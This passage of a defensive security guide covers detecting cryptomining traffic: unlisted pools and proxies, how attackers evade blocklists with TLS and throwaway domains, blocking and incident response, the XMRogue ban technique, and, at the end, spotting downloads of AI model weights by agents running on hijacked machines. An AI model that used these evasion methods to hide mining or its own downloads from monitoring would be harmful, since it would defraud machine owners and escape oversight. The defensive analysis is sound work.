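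Privacy inside the organisation also matters. CryptoCatch's classifier needs only addresses, ports, times and sizes, but MineShark's keyword search reads some contents, so the researchers limited it to suspicious connections and let people read only those that matched.

### Checking a claimed accuracy figure

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three common errors of method in every one. A few questions will expose most of the errors that matter for mining detectors:

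- How many harmless connections did the test include for each mining connection? If the data was balanced, recalculate the precision with the formula above and a realistic share of mining.
- Do the recall and the false-positive rate come from the same detector, threshold and test data? *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a detector may have fewer false alarms simply because it misses more attacks.
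- When did the researchers choose the threshold? If they adjusted it on the test data, expect worse results elsewhere.
- Did the mining and the harmless traffic come from the same network? If not, the detector may only have learned to tell the networks apart.
- How did the researchers know which connections were mining? If they relied on a signature or a list of pools, they may have counted unknown miners as harmless.
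- What does the figure count? If 500 people visit one website, a detector that mistakes it for a pool has made either 500 errors or one.
- Does the figure describe the classifier alone or the whole system? CryptoCatch's precision on the campus was 11% before probing and 100% after it.
- Has anyone run the detector on live traffic, and for how long? A low false-positive rate on recorded traffic may not last a day at a real gateway.

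## Finding miners that connect through proxies and private pools

An attacker can connect infected machines to an unlisted server instead of a public pool. The server is either a mining proxy, which passes work on to another pool, or a private pool, which looks for blocks itself. Lists of known pools miss these servers, and investigators lose some of their best evidence about the attacker. But every infected machine still has to exchange jobs and shares with the server.

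### What a relay changes

A mining proxy logs in to a public pool as if it were one very fast miner. It divides each job among the machines behind it, gives them an easier target than the pool's, and forwards only the shares that meet the pool's target. Zhang and colleagues note that XMRig's proxy program can cut the number of connections to the pool by a factor of up to 256, so a thousand infected machines could reach the pool through as few as four connections. The proxy gives each machine a different value for one of the nonce's four bytes, which lets 256 machines share a job without repeating each other's attempts. The other three bytes leave each machine about 16.8 million nonces to try, enough to keep a 1,700 H/s laptop busy for nearly three hours.

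Proxies also have legitimate uses. *CryptoCatch* found that three public pools develop their own proxy software, and the owner of a large mining farm might use a proxy just to use fewer connections.

When miners connect through a proxy, only the proxy needs the attacker's wallet address, so the address doesn't appear in the malware or the victim's traffic. An investigator then can't use the address to link break-ins, look up the attacker's earnings or report the wallet to the pool. The attacker can also switch wallets without changing anything on the infected machines.

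A private pool gets its block data directly from the cryptocurrency's network, so the attacker doesn't need a public pool, which could close their account. The attacker also keeps the whole reward. Some attackers use a much simpler relay, which forwards Stratum messages unchanged.

| | Address the miner contacts | Wallet address in the malware | What reaches a public pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | the public pool's | yes | one connection per machine |
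| Forwarding relay | the relay's | yes | one connection per machine, from the relay's address |
| Mining proxy | the proxy's | not needed | a few connections for all the machines |
| Private pool | the private pool's | not needed | nothing |

If the proxy runs on a machine inside the victim's network, a sensor at the gateway records only the proxy's connection to the pool. The proxy machine itself may not be mining. An investigator should therefore check which other internal machines connect to it before treating the incident as a single infection.

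### Why a private pool needs many machines

A private pool has to find its own blocks, so the formula for a miner working alone applies to all its machines together. Zhang and colleagues assume that an infected machine makes 1,000 attempts per second. At the October 2026 network rate of 7.17 GH/s, the waits would be:

| Infected machines | Expected wait for a block | Chance of finding no block in 30 days |
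|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 years | 97% |
| 100 | 100 days | 74% |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1 day | practically zero |

An attacker who runs a private pool earns the same on average as through a public pool, apart from the public pool's fee. But an attacker with a hundred machines would probably earn nothing in the first month, and the owners might clean many of the machines before the pool finds its first block. A proxy brings in money from the first day and doesn't need a copy of the blockchain. A private pool therefore makes sense mainly for an attacker with thousands of machines, especially one whose wallet the public pools have banned.

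Zhang and colleagues estimate that 134 campaigns mining only Monero had more than 200,000 victims in November 2022, or about 1,500 each on average. A campaign of that size would now wait about a week for a block, which is tolerable, but many campaigns must have been smaller and would wait longer. The study counts proxies and private pools together, but given these waits, most of the attackers' pools were probably proxies.

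### How Zhang and colleagues searched the internet

The search had two stages, both in 2022. From 24 May to 31 October, the researchers probed every combination of address and port that appeared in flow records supplied by an internet provider. They sent each combination six probes, trying each of the three Stratum variants with and without TLS. An average day's records contained 21.4 million combinations, which required about 128 million probes and took ten hours.

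Servers answered as pools on 425 ports. To narrow these down for a wider scan, the researchers added up how many days pools had been active on each port. The top 32 accounted for more than 80% of the total, led by the two web ports, 443 (19.2%) and 80 (15.2%). From 3 to 26 November, the researchers scanned those 32 ports across all of the roughly four billion possible IPv4 addresses and probed the servers they found.

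The two stages found 2,617 addresses that answered as pools. To separate public pools from unlisted ones, the researchers assumed that a public pool advertises on a website under its own domain. They searched a record of DNS answers going back to April 2018 for domain names that had pointed to the addresses, then tried to open those domains' home pages.

Only 654 of the 5,600 web addresses the researchers tried returned a page. A classifier labelled 112 of these pages as public pools, based on how often they used 11 words, such as "miner", "payout" and "hashrate". The researchers confirmed all 112 by hand and found one public pool that the classifier had missed because its home page had no text.

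This method probably overstates the number of unlisted pools, because it would count a public pool as unlisted if the pool's website had closed or was on a different domain. An unlisted pool isn't necessarily criminal, since a company can run one for its own machines. The domain count may also include unrelated websites that used the same addresses at some point since 2018.

### 7,629 unlisted pools

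Zhang and colleagues counted 7,629 unlisted pools on 2,113 addresses, since one server can host several pools. The pools used 17,488 domain names and were spread across 59 countries. Nearly half (47%) used the Monero variant of Stratum. The United States had 30% of the pools and China had 22%. Almost all of China's were in Hong Kong, where the mainland's strict rules on mining don't apply.

The worldwide scan missed 293 of the 2,113 addresses; those 293 appeared only in the flow records. The records came from a single provider, so the scan probably missed many more pools elsewhere. The missed pools may have used less common ports or closed before November.

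A defender who searches DNS logs for terms such as "pool", "mining" or "xmr" will find few unlisted pools. Only 5.9% of unlisted pools' domains contained such a term, compared with about 93% of public pools' domains.

In Zhang and colleagues' DNS records, a third of the unlisted pools' domains lasted less than a day, and nearly half lasted less than ten days. More than half of the public pools' domains lasted over a year. These are minimum lifespans, because the researchers measured the time between the first and last recorded DNS answers. A domain recorded only once would count as lasting less than a day, even if the attacker used it for a month.

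VirusTotal linked 23.3% of the unlisted pools' addresses to malicious activity but labelled only 3.3% of the domains as malicious. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the domains' short lives. Unrelated domains in the count could also explain some of it. The 23.3% isn't the share of pools that criminals used, because an address can be linked to malicious activity other than mining. For example, 20.6% of the addresses had hosted malware or malicious links, and 14.5% had exchanged traffic with malware during a test.

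The researchers also grouped malicious pools into 439 campaigns, linking pools that shared an address, a registered domain or the public key of a TLS certificate. One campaign belonged to the 8220 Gang, a known cryptojacking group, and had used 67 addresses and 131 domains since 2014. A defender who has found one unlisted pool can follow the same links to find others.

### Three methods of staying undetected

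Zhang and colleagues also examined three methods that attackers use to keep their pools running.

| Method | How common it was | Share of pools labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing the domain to the attacker's own server | 98.2% of campaigns in 2022, up from 84.1% in 2018 | 20.6% of addresses, against 82.5% for public pools |
| Spreading the miner through an existing botnet | 77 of the 439 campaigns | not measured |
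| Using TLS | 51.5% of unlisted pools | 9.6%, against 23.3% for all unlisted pools |

Before attackers ran their own servers, they would register a harmless-looking domain and point it to a public pool. The domain wasn't on any blocklist, but the connection still went to a known address. One campaign did this in 2020 and had moved to its own server by 2022. Security vendors had flagged 75.5% of the domains that had been aliases for public pools, but only 4.0% of those that pointed to the attacker's own server. The aliases may also have been older on average, which would have given vendors more time to find them.

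Attackers can distribute their mining program through an existing botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Of the 100 campaigns with the most DNS requests, 43% did this, compared with 21% of the next 100 and 5.4% of the rest. Botnets may have helped the top 100 grow, but the comparison doesn't show that botnets make a pool harder to detect.

Zhang and colleagues consider TLS the most effective of the three, because VirusTotal had labelled only 9.6% of the pools that used it. If the percentages all refer to the same pools, VirusTotal had labelled about 38% of those without TLS. But its labels come largely from companies that analyse malware and websites, not from sensors reading victims' traffic, so encryption may not be the main cause of the gap. Operators who use TLS may be more careful in other ways, or fewer of them may be criminals.

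Of 757 TLS pools that were still active on 10 November 2022, 66.5% used a self-signed certificate, which no recognised authority has checked, and 7.1% used an expired one. A defender can read the certificate by probing the server, even with TLS 1.3. Printers, routers and internal tools often have self-signed certificates too, so a self-signed certificate is only supporting evidence of a mining pool.

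### Miners whose pool had disappeared

To estimate what attackers earn, Zhang and colleagues registered nine expired domains that had belonged to malicious pools. Throughout December 2022, their server recorded login attempts and replied that the domain had changed hands, so that no machines would mine for the researchers. Six of the domains received login attempts, from 1,796 machines in 44 countries.

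The researchers estimate that these machines could have earned $1,270 in the month. Servers and domains cost them about $45, which gives the study's return on investment of 2,750%. That figure leaves out the cost of infecting the machines, which somebody else had already paid, so it is a better guide to the value of an abandoned botnet than to the profit a new attacker could expect.

The same calculation gives about $85,000 a month for the 134 Monero campaigns, or roughly 42 cents per victim. These figures could easily be too high, because the calculation assumes every machine mined continuously at 1,000 H/s.

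After an attacker abandons a pool, some miners become much easier to spot than they were while working, because they keep trying to log in again. One domain received 11.85 million requests from 609 machines, an average of one every 2.3 minutes from each. Another received only about 16 a day from each machine.

### Whether public pools prevent disguised traffic

Feng and colleagues argued in 2022 that public pools' rules keep cryptojackers from disguising their traffic. They accepted that a proxy, a VPN or Tor (an anonymity network that passes traffic through several relays) could hide mining from their detector, but they hadn't observed this in cryptojacking software at the time.

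The argument's weakest assumption is that cryptojackers depend on public pools. The *2022 Active Mining Trojan Review* by Antiy, a Chinese security company, describes mining proxies as popular and explains that they defeat blocklists by concealing the public pool. A 2014 study by Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, had already found unlisted pools in 26% of its malware samples.

A public pool's rules apply to a proxy's connection to the pool, but not to the traffic between the proxy and the infected machines.

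Feng and colleagues were probably right that most mining traffic keeps its standard form. All the public reports of cryptojacking malware that Zhang and colleagues came across during their study involved one of the three standard variants. Hiding the text with TLS takes less effort than using a custom protocol, which requires changes to both the miner and the pool. But the researchers' scan could only detect standard replies, so it can't show how many pools use a private protocol.

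Direct connections haven't gone away. Akamai wrote in March 2025 that miners using public pools were still the most common kind.

### Three campaigns behind relays

The same Akamai research describes three campaigns that used relays. The researchers first mapped the Monero network by connecting to it and collecting the addresses of its nodes. Every pool has to get its block data from this network, directly or indirectly. The map helped them find malware that contained a node's address, as well as miners that never contacted a node.

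The largest campaign had been running since at least June 2018. Its several proxies hid the individual victims, but the dashboard of Nanopool, a public pool, showed the proxies' combined hash rate of 5.6 MH/s, which Akamai equates to thousands of machines. The attacker had earned at least 1,702 XMR, worth about $280,000 at the time. The malware also left the mining program's status page open on port 999, so the researchers could find possible victims with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. An organisation could check its own machines for the same open port.

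The researchers found a second campaign, active since April 2022, because its miner contacted a server that wasn't on the map. To determine the type of server, they sent it several Stratum messages and compared its replies with those of XMRig's proxy and five public pools. The replies matched those of the proxy, which returns an error when it receives an unknown command, whereas the pools tend to ignore such commands.

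The researchers then submitted a fake result that the proxy would pass on. The resulting error showed that the proxy was connected to Nanopool. But they never found the wallet address, so they couldn't estimate the number of victims or the attacker's earnings.

Unlike an ordinary probe, this test sends a false share to a pool that isn't responsible for the attack. At least one pool blocked the researchers' address during the comparison.

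The third campaign used a forwarding relay, so the malware still contained the wallet address. The researchers looked up the address at public pools and found it at MoneroOcean. Over at least four months, the campaign had earned 1.158 XMR, about $180, which seems a poor return for malware with encryption and defences against analysis.

An organisation can also compare its connections with a map of Monero nodes. A match may reveal a machine that mines alone, or a private pool whose server also runs a node. It can also be a false alarm, because some nodes share a server with other services, such as a mirror of a popular collection of Python software. A miner behind a proxy produces no match unless the proxy's server also runs a node.

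### Encrypted proxies and tunnels

In 2023, Hu and colleagues tested whether a detector could find encrypted mining traffic that passes through a proxy. Their method, CMD-KST, uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as CJ-Sniffer does, but compares packet sizes as well as the intervals between packets. *CryptoCatch* describes CMD-KST's precision on this traffic as high but gives no figure. Without the recall and the proportion of harmless traffic, this result shows only that a proxy doesn't always destroy the traffic's pattern.

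MineShark found nearly all the mining in tests by Xi and colleagues, which included mining through proxies. Proxies set their own share difficulty, which changes how often shares arrive, so a detector's training data should include traffic from several proxies.

Mining is harder to detect inside a tunnel, such as a VPN, because the tunnel may also carry other programs' traffic. The sensor records the address of the tunnel's entry point but not that of the pool or proxy beyond it.

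A defender can sometimes at least recognise the tunnel. When a program inside it opens a TLS connection, the setup messages leave a pattern in the sizes and timing of the outer packets. *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (2024) describes classifiers that find this pattern without depending on a particular tunnelling protocol. A miner using TLS through a tunnel should produce the pattern, but so would a web browser. An alert is therefore most useful on a server that has no reason to use a tunnel.

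The method wouldn't detect an ordinary mining proxy, because the miner's TLS connection ends at the proxy and has no second TLS connection inside it.

### What remains visible before the first relay

Flow records still show the first relay's address and a connection that may last for hours while carrying very little data. If an unfamiliar domain first appeared in the DNS log an hour before such a connection, the domain is worth investigating even if it isn't on any list.

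Payload signatures still match unencrypted messages in the standard protocol, although the miner's username may no longer be a wallet address. If the connection uses TLS, detectors can still use packet sizes and timing, unless the attacker alters them.

A relay can't delay new jobs for long without costing the attacker money. If it held back every new Monero job for 20 seconds, about 15% of the machines' work would be out of date. Packets from the relay should therefore tend to arrive soon after new blocks, and a detector like MineHunter can look for that timing even when the pool behind the relay is unknown.

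Active probing can also confirm many relays, though some won't answer.

If the miner uses a tunnel that also carries other traffic, a sensor at the gateway may not be able to separate the mining packets from the rest. The defender then has to examine the machine itself, where the mining program still uses processor time and memory.

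## Blocking mining traffic and responding to an alert

A miner that can't reach a pool or proxy earns nothing, so the quickest way to end the theft is to cut its connection. An organisation can refuse the DNS lookup, block the pool or proxy's address, drop messages that match a signature, or let its own servers reach only approved destinations. None of these removes the intruder, who may still have a password or another way into the machine, so the organisation should also investigate the alert.

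### Choosing where to block

| Method | What it stops | What it misses | What it can break | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the DNS lookup | miners that look up a listed name through the organisation's resolver | numeric addresses, outside resolvers, unlisted names | access to the pools' websites | light, if a threat feed supplies the names |
| Block the address | connections to listed servers, with or without a lookup | unlisted servers and a pool's new addresses | harmless sites at the same address | constant, because addresses change hands |
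| Drop messages that match a signature | unencrypted mining on any server | TLS and renamed messages | programs whose messages resemble Stratum | occasional new rules |
| Allow only approved destinations | almost any pool, proxy or tunnel | traffic through an approved destination | any service that nobody remembered to approve | a review whenever the server's software changes |

NIST, the US standards agency, recommends filtering at the DNS resolver wherever technically feasible. According to its March 2026 guide to DNS security, the resolver usually responds to a lookup of a blocked name by saying the name doesn't exist, and it can log the attempt as a sign of infection. If the resolver takes its blocklist from a threat feed, a new block can cover the whole network within minutes.

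The filter only protects machines that use it, so NIST advises letting only authorised DNS servers send lookups to the internet. This requires firewall rules for port 53 (ordinary lookups) and port 853 (DNS over TLS and DNS over QUIC). DNS over HTTPS shares a port with web traffic, so the defender has to block the known services by name and address.

A DNS block has no effect on a miner that is already connected, and that connection may last for days. Blocking the pool's IP address can cut the connection, but some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. Whoever adds the rule should check the flow records to confirm that the old connection has ended.

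A device that drops messages has to sit in the path of the traffic instead of reading a copy, so a fault in it can interrupt everyone's connections. But it stops an unencrypted miner at the login, before the pool has sent a job. If the mining is encrypted, a defender can block the server after a probe has confirmed that it is a pool.

DNS filtering is the sensible first step because it is inexpensive and rarely disrupts legitimate traffic. For servers, allowing connections only to approved destinations gives much stronger protection.

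### Allow-lists for servers

An allow-list requires the defender to know what the organisation's own servers do, whereas the first three methods require knowing something about the miner. A web server might need to reach a database, a DNS resolver, a payment company and a source of software updates. If the firewall blocks everything else, a miner on that server can't reach a large public pool or an encrypted proxy that the attacker rented an hour ago.

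Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommend restricting servers' outbound web traffic in a joint advisory, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020). NIST similarly suggests using DNS rules to restrict factory equipment and internet-connected devices to the systems they need. This approach suits such devices because their destinations rarely change, but it works poorly for office laptops, whose users visit new websites every day.

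A practical way to build the list is to record a server's outbound connections for several weeks, ask its owner to explain each destination, and run the rules in report-only mode before enforcing them. The recording may miss a licence check that runs once a quarter, which will then fail later. It will also include the traffic of any miner that was already running, and someone may approve the miner's pool by mistake.

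A miner can also get through by using an approved destination. If the list includes a cloud provider's whole address range, an attacker can rent a server there. A miner might also use DNS, because malware can hide data in lookups and their answers, and a miner's traffic of only about 700 bytes a minute might fit. NIST advises watching for machines that make unusually many lookups or request odd-looking names.

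An attacker who has stolen a cloud administrator's credentials can change the firewall. Datadog's monitoring rule *Google Compute Engine firewall egress rule opened to the world* raises an alert when someone creates an outbound firewall rule that covers every address on the internet, which may be a sign of mining. An organisation that relies on allow-lists needs such an alert.

### Why a block isn't a cure

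XMRig's configuration can list several pools, and the program tries the next one when the first stops responding. If the first is on the blocklist and the second is an unlisted proxy, the block makes the miner switch to the proxy, where the defender can no longer see it.

The intruder may also have access to much more than one machine. In a campaign that began in November 2025, attackers used stolen AWS credentials to mine on customers' cloud services, and had miners running within ten minutes of getting in. Blocking one machine's traffic wouldn't stop someone with those credentials from starting another machine. The attackers also turned on a setting that prevents deletion, so customers had to turn it off before they could delete the machines.

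The five agencies' advisory lists blocking an attacker's servers too early as a common mistake. New servers are cheap, so the attacker moves to another one and the defender loses sight of the activity. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners also warn against playing "whack-a-mole" by blocking one address after another without finding out what the program is and how it got there.

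Their advice covers all kinds of intrusion, including those where it helps to watch quietly for a while. Mining is different because the bill grows by the hour. Google Cloud also warns that intruders can install further malware less than an hour after first getting in. It seems reasonable to spend an hour, but not a week, copying evidence before cutting off a miner. Permanent DNS blocks are still worth having, as long as each refused lookup raises an alert.

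### The response in order

To preserve evidence, a responder should first save the DNS, flow and address-translation logs, because old entries may expire. Next is the machine's memory, which is lost when the machine is switched off. It may contain the miner's settings, including a wallet address that the malware keeps encrypted on disk. The responder should also record the running programs, which program started each one, the open connections and the scheduled tasks. On a cloud server, a disk snapshot is quick to make but doesn't normally include the memory. The team should discuss the incident outside the affected network, because the intruder may be reading messages there.

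Not all vendors recommend the same order of response steps. Datadog's *Publicly accessible EC2 instance performed cryptomining operations* suggests taking a snapshot before isolating the instance. AWS's *Remediating a potentially compromised Amazon EC2 instance* recommends first identifying the machine, then looking for malware and removing it. Datadog's order is safer because deleting the miner can destroy the evidence of how it arrived.

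After tracing the alert to a machine, the responder should find out who owns it and what it can reach, because a server with administrator credentials needs a more urgent response than a test server.

The responder should ask the machine's owner whether anyone authorised the mining, since the owner may use the machine for cryptocurrency. Google Cloud recommends labelling projects that do heavy scientific computing, so that responders can distinguish them from mining. Scientific computing can account for a busy processor or a high bill, but not for a connection to a mining pool. If the owner can't explain the connection promptly, the responder should treat it as a break-in.

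Cutting off the machine's network access while leaving it switched on stops the mining and keeps the memory intact. Responders will need one restricted connection to it.

**Finding the way in.** Intruders usually get in through a weak or stolen password, unpatched software, a configuration mistake or a stolen access token. Changing one password as soon as the alert arrives may achieve little, because the intruder may have others. The agencies recommend a planned reset that covers every affected account. Rebuilding the machine is safer than deleting the miner, but a backup made after the break-in may contain the intruder's tools, and a clean backup still has the original weakness. Google Cloud tells customers to check that they have both removed the miner and fixed that weakness.

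The responder searches the DNS and flow records for every other machine that contacted the same pool or the server the miner came from. The search should go back well before the first alert. It may find machines that downloaded the miner but never connected to the pool, perhaps because a block stopped them.

### Mining on an AI gateway

A case from June 2026 shows how much of this a network sensor can supply. The security company Darktrace describes it in *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*. One of its customers rented a server in Amazon's cloud, named LiteLLM-Proxy. LiteLLM is a free program that passes requests from an organisation's software to AI models. The server had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs such models.

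The server accepted logins from any internet address over SSH, a standard tool for controlling a machine remotely. Before the mining began, the sensor recorded many short connections to the SSH port, mostly from one address, which suggested that someone was guessing passwords. The server then downloaded 3.42 MB over an unencrypted web connection from an address that appeared to host a ZIP file containing XMRig.

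A few minutes later, on 12 June, the server connected to a mining pool on port 443, then connected repeatedly to the same hostname. These repeated connections triggered a high-priority mining alert. A Darktrace analyst reviewed the alert and notified the customer, and the incident ended when the server was shut down.

The alert showed only that the server kept contacting a known pool. Together with the download, this makes mining very likely. Darktrace had network records but no logs from the server, so it couldn't tell whether any of the SSH logins had succeeded or how the miner had started. It interprets the repeated connections as a miner fetching work and returning results. However, a working miner normally does both over one long connection, so some of the repeated connections may have been failed attempts. Darktrace doesn't give the length of each connection or the number of bytes,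 which would help to settle this.

Its report also gives the hostname as `pool.hasvault.pro`, probably a misspelling of `pool.hashvault.pro`, a public Monero pool. A defender who searched logs for the published spelling would probably find nothing.

A DNS filter that listed the pool's real name could have stopped the mining. A payload signature couldn't have matched the encrypted messages. An allow-list would have been the best protection, because an AI gateway needs to reach few destinations, and the firewall would have blocked both the miner's download and its connection to the pool. But an intruder with an SSH login could still have uploaded the miner over SSH and used the server's permission to reach Bedrock.

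On 13 June, unusual activity began on another of the customer's accounts. Someone used its long-term access key from an IP address in Vietnam, checked how much email the account could send, tried to list and run AI models on Bedrock, and tried to create a new user. The model requests failed. Darktrace found too little evidence to link this activity to the miner, but if the same intruder was responsible, shutting down the server had not ended the intrusion.

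In SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), Sean Malone, head of security at the identity company BeyondTrust, says this kind of attack has been familiar since at least 2018. He thinks the gateway matters because it concentrates credentials and permissions in one place. That is a good reason to investigate a mining alert on such a server more thoroughly than the stolen computing power alone would justify.

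### Asking a pool to ban a wallet

An organisation can protect its own machines without outside help, but the attacker's other victims' machines will keep mining. A public pool can stop all the machines that use the same wallet by closing the attacker's account. The responder should send the pool the wallet address, along with the times and network addresses of the connections. The wallet address may appear in an unencrypted login or in the miner's settings.

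Akamai considers such requests slow and complicated because they depend on a third party. The pool has to decide whether to believe a stranger's evidence, and it earns a fee from the accused account. A ban also applies only at that pool, so the attacker can move to another. An attacker whose machines connect directly to the pool has to send each of them new settings to do this, but an attacker using a proxy doesn't.

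### Using bad shares to get a proxy banned

In June 2025, Maor Dahan of Akamai published a way to get a proxy banned without asking the pool. It exploits the pool's defense against invalid shares, which take processing time to check and could overload the server in large numbers. Most pools temporarily ban a miner that sends them. Since a pool treats a proxy as one miner, enough invalid shares from a single machine will get the proxy banned, and all the machines behind it will stop earning.

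Dahan's tool, XMRogue, logs in to the proxy as if it were another infected machine and receives a job. It then returns shares that pass the proxy's checks but fail the pool's. XMRig's proxy program checks that the miner has used its assigned part of the nonce and that the hash it reports is low enough. The pool also repeats the calculation and finds that the reported hash is false.

Akamai tried this on a campaign that used several proxies, which its researchers had earlier traced to Nanopool. The main proxy's hash rate fell from 3.3 million hashes per second to zero. Akamai valued that proxy's output at $26,000 a year and reports that the campaign's annual income fell from almost $50,000 to $12,000.

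Subtracting $26,000 from $50,000 leaves about $24,000, so something else must account for roughly another $12,000 of the fall. The attacker may have lost machines, or the price of Monero may have changed. Both totals are yearly rates, not measured losses. Pools' bans are usually temporary, so the attacker loses a year's income only if the proxy stays offline or someone keeps sending bad shares.

The method depends on several conditions:

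- The attacker uses a proxy that passes work to someone else's pool. A private pool would ban only the tester.
- The proxy accepts strangers. A password would keep the tool out.
- The proxy forwards the false shares. One that repeated the full calculation would catch them, at the cost of more processing.
- The pool punishes invalid shares by banning the sender.

XMRogue has a second mode for miners that connect directly to a public pool. It sends thousands of logins using the attacker's wallet to trigger a pool rule, found by Akamai, that bans a wallet for an hour if more than 1,000 machines log in with it. In a test on a small campaign at MoneroOcean, mining stopped but recovered after the logins ended. Keeping the wallet banned would require continually sending the pool false logins. The same rule gives attackers with more than 1,000 machines a good reason to use a proxy.

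Neither mode removes the malware. Dahan said in CSO's *Akamai proposes tool to defang cryptomining botnets* that XMRogue was a proof of concept and not ready for production use. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, called the work a rare win for defenders but expected smarter botnets to adapt.

### Who should attack the attacker's servers

XMRogue sends messages that the proxy accepts from anyone, so it doesn't need to break in. These messages get the proxy banned under the pool's own rules. Dahan points out that one organisation can free every victim of a botnet, including those who never knew about the infection.

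The objection is that a private company is deliberately disabling a server it doesn't own. The server may belong to another victim, and the pool has to process false shares although it did nothing wrong. Identifying the target correctly is also difficult, because legitimate mining farms use the same proxy software. Akamai argues that a legitimate miner could recover quickly by changing its address or wallet, but an owner who doesn't know what happened wouldn't know to do that. The law may treat disabling a server from outside the same way as breaking in. In the United Kingdom, for example, intentionally impairing a computer's operation without authority can be a crime.

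The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Cyber Hygiene Compendium* (2020) urged policymakers not to encourage dangerous "hack back", meaning private retaliation against attackers, but also not to ban useful defences accidentally. Fernando Montenegro, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CSO that actions like Akamai's seemed more like a public response than a job for individual organisations.

Police forces are increasingly able to do that job. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how Western law enforcement agencies have expanded their ability to disrupt criminals' systems across borders. Akamai itself helped take down several large botnets in 2026, including Aisuru, which issued more than 200,000 attack commands according to court documents. An official operation takes longer to arrange than sending a few bad shares, but a court or police force is then responsible for choosing the target.

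Most organisations should therefore avoid using XMRogue and instead report the proxy's address to the police and the largest Monero pools. A pool can check whether that address is logged in and which wallet it uses, then ban the wallet. This won't work if the proxy contacts the pool from a different address, but it puts nobody else's server at risk.

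## Detecting the download of AI model weights

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task by running commands and reading the results. On a hijacked machine, it needs access to a model rather than a mining pool. It can send requests to a model on someone else's servers or run its own copy, but to run a copy it must first download the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. These files often take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so the transfer is easy to see in flow records, though it is much harder to tell whether anyone authorised it.

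### How large the weights are

A simple rule gives the approximate size:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the numbers that training has set. A model with 30 billion of them at 16 bits each takes up 60 GB. Rounding each number to 4 bits reduces that to 15 GB but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

The leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are far larger. DeepSeek (2026) reports 552 billion parameters for its V4.1-Flash, and Moonshot AI reports 2.8 trillion for its Kimi K3.1 Pro (*Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). The Kimi weights appeared on the hosting site Hugging Face in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Mistral's Large 4 has one trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

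Model files tend to be somewhat larger than the rule predicts. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, also has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 4-bit weights, which should come to 1.4 TB. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) puts the download at about 1.56 TB, in 96 files of mostly 16 GB each. The difference probably comes from parameters Moonshot kept at higher precision and the scaling factors 4-bit formats need.

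The advertised parameter count can also be incomplete. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that converts models for smaller computers, lists another 196 billion parameters in a lookup table. Unsloth's lossless version of the model is 508.4 GB. A version labeled "1-bit" is still 250.4 GB because it uses an average of about 2.7 bits per parameter.

The table shows how long some of these downloads would take if they had the whole internet connection to themselves.

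| Model | Size | Time at 1 Gbps | Time at 100 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 30 billion parameters, 4 bits | 15 GB | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 30 billion parameters, 16 bits | 60 GB | 8 minutes | 80 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Unsloth's lossless version | 508 GB | 68 minutes | 11 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |

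Few stolen machines could run the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators for Kimi K3, according to 爱范儿. Unsloth's 1-bit version of V4.1-Flash can run on a computer with about 128 GB of memory because its lookup table can stay on disk, but the computer still has to download all 250 GB. An intruder with one stolen server would more likely choose a model of around 30 billion parameters, which fits on a single data-centre graphics processor.

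### Comparison with mining traffic

Feng and colleagues stored about 750 hours of mining traffic in 250 MB, or roughly 8 MB a day. That is more than the 1 MB a day estimated earlier for a typical Monero miner, probably in part because their recordings include Ethereum mining, where jobs arrive more often. Even at 8 MB a day, a miner would take about 20 years to exchange as much data as one 60 GB download.

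| | Mining | Downloading a 60 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| DNS log | the pool's name, perhaps only once in several days | the hosting site's name, shortly before the transfer |
| Flow records | a connection that lasts for hours or days and carries very little | a few large inbound transfers, over within minutes or hours |
| Afterwards | the traffic continues for as long as the miner earns money | the machine has no further need to contact the site |
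| One packet in a thousand sampled | six or seven messages a day | about 40,000 packets |

Sampling hides most of an encrypted miner's timing pattern, but it barely affects an estimate of how much data a machine received.

CJ-Sniffer won't find downloads of AI model weights, because its size filter removes that traffic. A defender needs a separate rule that adds up the data each machine receives.

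The defender also has much less time to act. Cutting a miner's connection stops its earnings even if it has been running for a month, but blocking the hosting site is useless once the download has finished, because the model then runs on the stolen machine. At 1 Gbps, a 60 GB download may finish before anyone has read the alert, and the defender then has to isolate the machine.

Old logs matter more for detecting a download than for detecting a miner, because a miner produces new evidence every day and a download produces it only once. If an organisation deletes its flow records after 30 days, the remaining records won't show how an agent that arrived six weeks ago got its weights.

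### What a Hugging Face download looks like

Hugging Face's *Xet is on the Hub* explains that the uploading program cuts a large file into chunks of about 64 KB and packs them into blocks of about 64 MB for storage. A 60 GB model consists of more than 900,000 chunks but only about 940 blocks. *From Chunks to Blocks* explains that the chunks are packed because requesting each one separately could generate millions of requests for a single download.

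Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* describes how a program gets a file back:

1. It requests the file's layout from Hugging Face. For large files, the documentation recommends doing this in batches of 10 GB.
2. The reply lists the blocks that contain the file's chunks. For each block, it gives a temporary web address that allows access only to the necessary parts.
3. The program downloads those parts, often several at once. Hugging Face's own software opens more simultaneous downloads when the network is fast and fewer when it is congested.
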